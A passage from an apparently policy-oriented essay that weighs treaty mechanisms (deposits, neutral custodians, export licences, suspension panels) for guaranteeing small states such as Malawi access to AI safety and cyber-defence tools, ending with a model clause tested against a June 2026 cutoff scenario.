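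Malawi's position is weaker than the first row suggests. Its cooperation alone might be worth only 0.1 a year to the United States, or 0.9 over the whole future, so nearly all of the deterrent would have to come from a deposit. A treaty with 50 recipients would deter cheating more strongly if all of them stopped cooperating when the supplier cheated one, but only if they followed through.

States have used deposits before. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, Iran placed $1 billion in an account in the Netherlands to pay Americans who won claims before a special tribunal. The account paid many awards, although Iran later broke its promise to top it up. But Iran agreed to this because the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian money. Malawi holds no American money, so it could get a deposit only as part of a larger bargain.

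### Ways to strengthen the promise

The simplest protection is to deliver the tools in advance, because Malawi would not need to sue for a filter already running in its capital, Lilongwe. The filter would still need updates, but if they came every three months, a sudden cutoff would leave the ministry with a version at most three months out of date.

Some tools are too dangerous to give every ministry, or too large for a ministry to run. A neutral custodian could hold copies of these tools, much as the international fuel bank holds uranium. Many companies that buy software already have a third party keep the source code and release it if the seller goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The custodian of an advanced model would also need chips and engineers to run it, and strong security because thieves would want the copy. The treaty should require the custodian to start the service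 after a 24-hour outage, because first deciding whether the supplier had behaved badly would take much longer.

A trustee can hold money more easily than an AI model. If donors paid the trustee ten years of contributions at the start, later parliaments couldn't refuse to pay, as they can with the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. Scholefield and colleagues cite research which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms, which gives some support for making money central to an access clause. But donors may not want to pay ten years in advance, and money can't buy a model that no government will let its companies sell.

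Contracts with companies, like those the WHO has with flu vaccine makers, bind the party that owns the tool. They can provide for arbitration, and under a 1958 convention with more than 170 members, a customer that wins can ask courts in those countries to enforce the award against the company's assets. An export ban would excuse the company from delivering, but the contract could require it to pay a refund and the cost of a replacement, since an export ban doesn't normally stop a company from paying its debts. The company would charge more to accept this risk, and it might not be willing to negotiate with a customer as small as Malawi. Ho and colleagues' Collaborative could help by signing for many countries at once.

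Countries can also link access to something the supplier wants. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea made their help with American export controls conditional on access for every treaty member, Malawi would benefit from leverage it lacks. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", so they may have their own reasons to ask for this. But they would have to risk a quarrel with the United States on Malawi's behalf. Linked promises can also fail together, as when the freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants ended soon after the country stopped getting oil.

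A standing export licence would let companies send listed tools to listed recipients without asking each time. This would protect recipients from slow officials, but much less from a new government that might withdraw the licence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips and model weights, with almost no restrictions on close allies. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Congress could make a licence more durable by writing it into law, but that would also make it harder to withdraw if a recipient became hostile.

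Having several suppliers helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If both are American companies and the most likely cause is a US government order, the chance is close to 10%. Malawi's staff would also have to learn and test two systems, which is a serious burden for a team of five.

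### The power to cut off access

Most of these measures make access more reliable by making it harder to cut off, which is a problem if the recipient misuses the tool or lets someone steal it. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. He wants sharing to empower recipients and to withstand their defection, but leaves open how to achieve both.

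The two draft treaties give more attention to how AI could be stopped. Article IV of Miotti's text would have states regularly test whether they can halt a dangerous AI project or stop a dangerous model from spreading, for example by withdrawing access to it. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow controls inside AI chips that let the council switch them off remotely if it could not verify how the owner was using them. These are reasonable precautions against a system that might kill millions of people, but a government that runs its hospital network on such chips has to plan for the possibility that they will be switched off.

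Nobody needs this power for most safety tools. The smallest SEA-Guard filter has 4 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining the filter on 100 million tokens of new examples would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Scher and colleagues propose some of the strictest limits anyone has drafted, but they would leave training runs unmonitored below 10²² operations, about 4,000 times as many. They would also leave alone groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even under these limits, Malawi could run and retrain its own filter without anyone's permission.

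The supplier of a model that finds software flaws has to be able to cut off a criminal gang within minutes if the gang steals a ministry's login details. A treaty can allow this but require the supplier to suspend only the compromised user instead of the whole country, give a reason, and restore access after a fixed time unless an independent panel agrees to an extension. The American order of June 2026 met none of these conditions. It applied to every foreigner and had no end date.

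Another limit is to require consensus, as in the council Scher and colleagues propose, so that neither the United States nor China could switch off another country's chips alone. The two powers could still agree to punish a recipient, so a treaty could add a council member chosen by the recipients. Shared control is slow, however, and an attack may spread while the members argue. It also wouldn't protect access to models hosted in the United States.

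A treaty could instead require a supplier that suspends a country's access to pay for a replacement service from the first day. The supplier would still suspend access if it feared a disaster, but it would hesitate to do so over a trade quarrel. It would owe the payment whatever its reason, so no judge would have to read secret intelligence first.

The amount a supplier forfeits for withholding access should not be too high. In the earlier calculation, a deposit of 12 made the supplier deliver even though withholding was worth 20 to it. That is a good result if the supplier wanted an advantage for its own banks, but a terrible one if it wanted to stop thieves from shutting down power stations. A sensible amount would be close to what the recipient loses, so that the supplier has to take that loss into account. The supplier should risk the full deposit only if it refuses to explain itself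 or ignores the panel.

### A model clause and a test

A clause that combines these ideas might read as follows.

1. *Tools to keep.* Every three months, each supplier state shall ensure that its companies deliver the current version of every filter, test suite and monitor listed in the annex, with the weights, code and instructions. Recipients may keep, run and change their copies permanently.
2. *Hosted models.* Each supplier state shall ensure that its companies give access to the listed cyber-defence models to every response team that passes a published security check.
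3. *Licences.* Each supplier state shall issue the necessary export licences before the treaty takes effect.
4. *Reserve.* A custodian shall keep an older cyber-defence model running on computers outside the supplier states. It shall open the reserve to any approved team that loses a hosted model for more than 24 hours, unless the supplier has shown evidence against that team.
5. *Suspension.* A supplier may suspend a user at once if it has evidence of theft or misuse. It shall give the custodian its reasons within 24 hours. A suspension ends after 14 days unless a panel of three independent experts extends it.
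6. *Payment.* Each supplier state shall leave a deposit with the custodian. If it suspends users without evidence against them, the custodian shall pay for their replacement services from the first day. If the supplier gives no reasons or disobeys the panel, it loses the whole deposit.
7. *Security.* A state may stop future deliveries to protect its essential security. It may not recall delivered tools, block the reserve or take back the deposit.
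8. *Leaving.* A state that leaves shall give one year's notice and remains bound during that year.

Suppose the events of June 2026 happen again under this treaty. On a Friday evening, the Commerce Department tells an American company to stop serving all foreigners because spies may have broken into one ministry in another country. At the same time, Malawi's response team is fighting criminals who have locked the computers of three hospitals.

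The company obeys, as it did in 2026, and the team loses its best model. The export licence doesn't prevent this, because the government that issued it can override it. But the ministry's filters and monitors keep working, because they run on its own machines. On Saturday evening the custodian opens the reserve. The older model finds two of the flaws the criminals are using and misses a third, which only the newer model would have found. The custodian also starts paying an outside firm to help, since nobody has accused Malawi's team of anything.

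The United States has until Saturday evening to give its reasons. If it shows evidence about the compromised ministry, the panel can extend the ministry's suspension and tell the supplier to restore access for everyone else. The United States must then restore that access or lose its deposit. If it considers the threat grave enough, it will give up the money, and Malawi will have to manage with the reserve.

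Malawi ends up better off than foreign partners were in 2026, but the clause has two weak points in this crisis. First, the team has no advanced model for the first 24 hours, when the hospitals are in the most danger. The custodian could cut the wait to an hour by keeping enough chips idle, but that would cost more. Second, the host country might give in to American pressure and close the reserve. A second site, in a country with different allies, would make that less likely.

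The harder problem is getting the United States to sign. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would also have to approve the money for the deposit. If the United States refused the deposit, the recipients could still ask for the regular deliveries and the reserve. Other countries would not need Washington's agreement to pay for the reserve and stock it with an open model from France or China, after checking the model for backdoors.
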